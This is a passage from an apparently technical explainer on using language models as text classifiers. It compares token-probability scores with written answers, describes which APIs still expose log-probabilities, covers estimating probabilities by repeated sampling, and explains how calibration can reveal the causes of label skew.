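The written answers were more accurate for every model. The gap was generally wider in models with more disagreement, though it was widest in Llama-2 13B, at 7.4 points. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement in Llama-2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model refused to answer about half of them. It also refused to answer all of MMLU's questions on moral scenarios. A model used to classify hateful tweets could also refuse to answer.

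Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced disagreement on the survey in five of the six models. Showing the answer format with a dummy question answered "C" usually produced more disagreement than the strictest instruction. With this template, the first-token scores of Llama-2 70B favoured "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token scores. The two were about equally robust only in Mistral, where they mostly agreed.

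Real labelled examples may reduce the problem, because they show the model where to put the label. Guo and Yuan compared the two kinds of answer in 1,502 set-ups, nearly all with examples in the prompt. In 88% of the set-ups, the share of answers going to each label differed by less than 10 percentage points. The shares can be equal even when the two kinds of answer disagree on individual texts, so this is weaker evidence that they match than Wang and colleagues' comparison would give.

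It makes sense to treat the scores and the written answers as two classifiers and test both on the labelled texts. If the calibrated scores do better, the application can use them and ignore the written answers. If it has to use the written answers, calibrating the scores will not change its output.

### Which services still return token probabilities

The most capable commercial models often no longer allow this choice. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of late November 2026, requests can ask for log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so a classifier that needs probabilities has to use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

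Developers request the probabilities through the "include" field, as OpenAI's *Create a model response* explains. They should check that the response contains them. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted probabilities for classification labels reports that both models returned an empty list whenever the user turned on structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini but has since removed them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. A year later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked why they were missing and was told on Google's developer forum that 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs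 disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes a classifier that had worked without trouble until the service began rejecting its requests that day.

Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface accepts a request for log-probabilities but ignores it. The Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field as ignored, and the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says that most unsupported fields produce no error message.

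Open models avoid these restrictions because a user who runs the model can read every probability. This doesn't require a data centre, since the *TriCalRAG* tests ran models with 14 and 22 billion parameters on a workstation with one 96-gigabyte graphics card.

### Working without probabilities

Without token probabilities, a user can estimate an answer's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies. If 18 of 20 replies are "hate", the estimate is 0.90. The temperature, which controls how random the replies are, should be 1, because lower values inflate the share of the most likely answer. Anthropic's newer models don't accept lower values.

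Bhatt and Ivanova warn that sampling may be less precise, and a simple calculation shows why. An estimate of 0.90 from 20 replies has a standard error of 0.07. Reducing this to 0.01, enough to tell a tweet at 0.90 from one at 0.93, takes about 900 replies per tweet. Tweets are even harder to tell apart when the model is overconfident. A tweet with a true probability of 0.98 gets 20 identical replies about two thirds of the time, so it often looks the same as a tweet at 0.999.

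The average over a large batch is much easier to estimate, since the errors for individual tweets largely cancel out. Sampling can therefore measure label bias quite well but correct it only for texts on which the model's label varies between samples. With models that reason before answering, sampling has the advantage that the replies reflect the whole process, whereas the probability of the final label, read after the reasoning, may be close to 0 or 1 almost every time.

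Changing the prompt may work better. *TriCalRAG* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on extracts from computer logs, half of which showed a fault. On logs from a supercomputer, the model flagged 92% of the extracts when given only an instruction. Adding the three most similar labelled extracts to the prompt reduced this to 57% and raised F1 from 0.704 to 0.938. F1 also rose on the other three collections, though on one of them the model still flagged only 17%. The longer prompts raised the cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 extracts, and the user needs labelled texts to search. Each condition ran only once, but the largest improvements are too big to be noise.

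### Using calibration to find the cause of a skew

Calibration can be informative even when the finished classifier doesn't use it. Bhatt and Ivanova point out that if removing label bias leaves accuracy unchanged, the bias was not limiting accuracy, and the user can look for other causes of error. Two studies from autumn 2026 used calibration this way.

**Fault diagnosis from logs.** *TriCalRAG* began with a skew in written answers. With only an instruction, Mistral-Small flagged at least 98.7% of the extracts in three of the four log collections. Its accuracy there was 50.0% to 50.7%, no better than guessing, yet its F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 looked respectable. Adding two fixed examples could reverse the skew, with as few as 1.6% of extracts flagged. Using labelled examples similar to the extract being classified kept the share flagged between 15% and 85% in seven of eight set-ups.

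The researchers then asked whether a fixed preference for one label explained the skew. If it did, contextual calibration (CC) and BC should have removed it. But when they used token probabilities instead of written answers, neither method consistently made the answers more balanced. They concluded that similar examples have an effect that correcting a fixed preference does not reproduce.

This conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it seems because CC and BC can both put the cut-off in the wrong place even when the preference is fixed. The AUC would have been a better guide because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. A high AUC would mean that a different cut-off could still correct the classifier.

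The skew also depends on the logs. Without examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-70B both flagged too many extracts in the same two collections and too few in the other two. Two unrelated models are unlikely to share this pattern by chance. It resembles domain-label bias, which also tends to affect the same datasets in different models.

Guo and Yuan tested models that had collapsed onto one label, including three diffusion language models, which write their answers over several steps. BC rebalanced the answers in all 45 collapsed cases. Guo and Yuan took this as a sign that the bias does not depend on the text, since subtracting one constant was enough to correct it.

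Restored accuracy is better evidence than restored balance that the model can distinguish the texts. On a balanced test set, cutting the scores at their average will usually split the answers fairly evenly, even if the scores are random. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, so in those the model had distinguished the texts all along, but a constant preference for one answer had hidden it. Of the other nine, CC repaired one, and none of the corrections that Guo and Yuan tried repaired the remaining eight.

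In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label names, the model already leaned towards the same label when the prompt contained no examples, which suggests that the preference often doesn't come from the examples. The frequency of the label names in ordinary text was a poor predictor of which label the model preferred. In the 14 cases where one name was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model collapsed onto the more common name only seven times. This is evidence against the simplest version of common token bias, but 14 cases is a small sample, and many of the label names, such as "circle" and "square", were unrelated to the task.

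Correcting the scores did not reliably correct the text that the diffusion models wrote. When Guo and Yuan applied CC's correction at every step of writing, it repaired only four of 96 set-ups, though some of the 96 had worked properly to begin with. In one of the four, LLaDA's share of "positive" answers to film reviews fell from 89% to 51%. But one chat-tuned diffusion model kept writing "true" for 69% to 99% of the texts in a true-or-false task, even though using its scores from a single pass classified 65% to 94% of them correctly.
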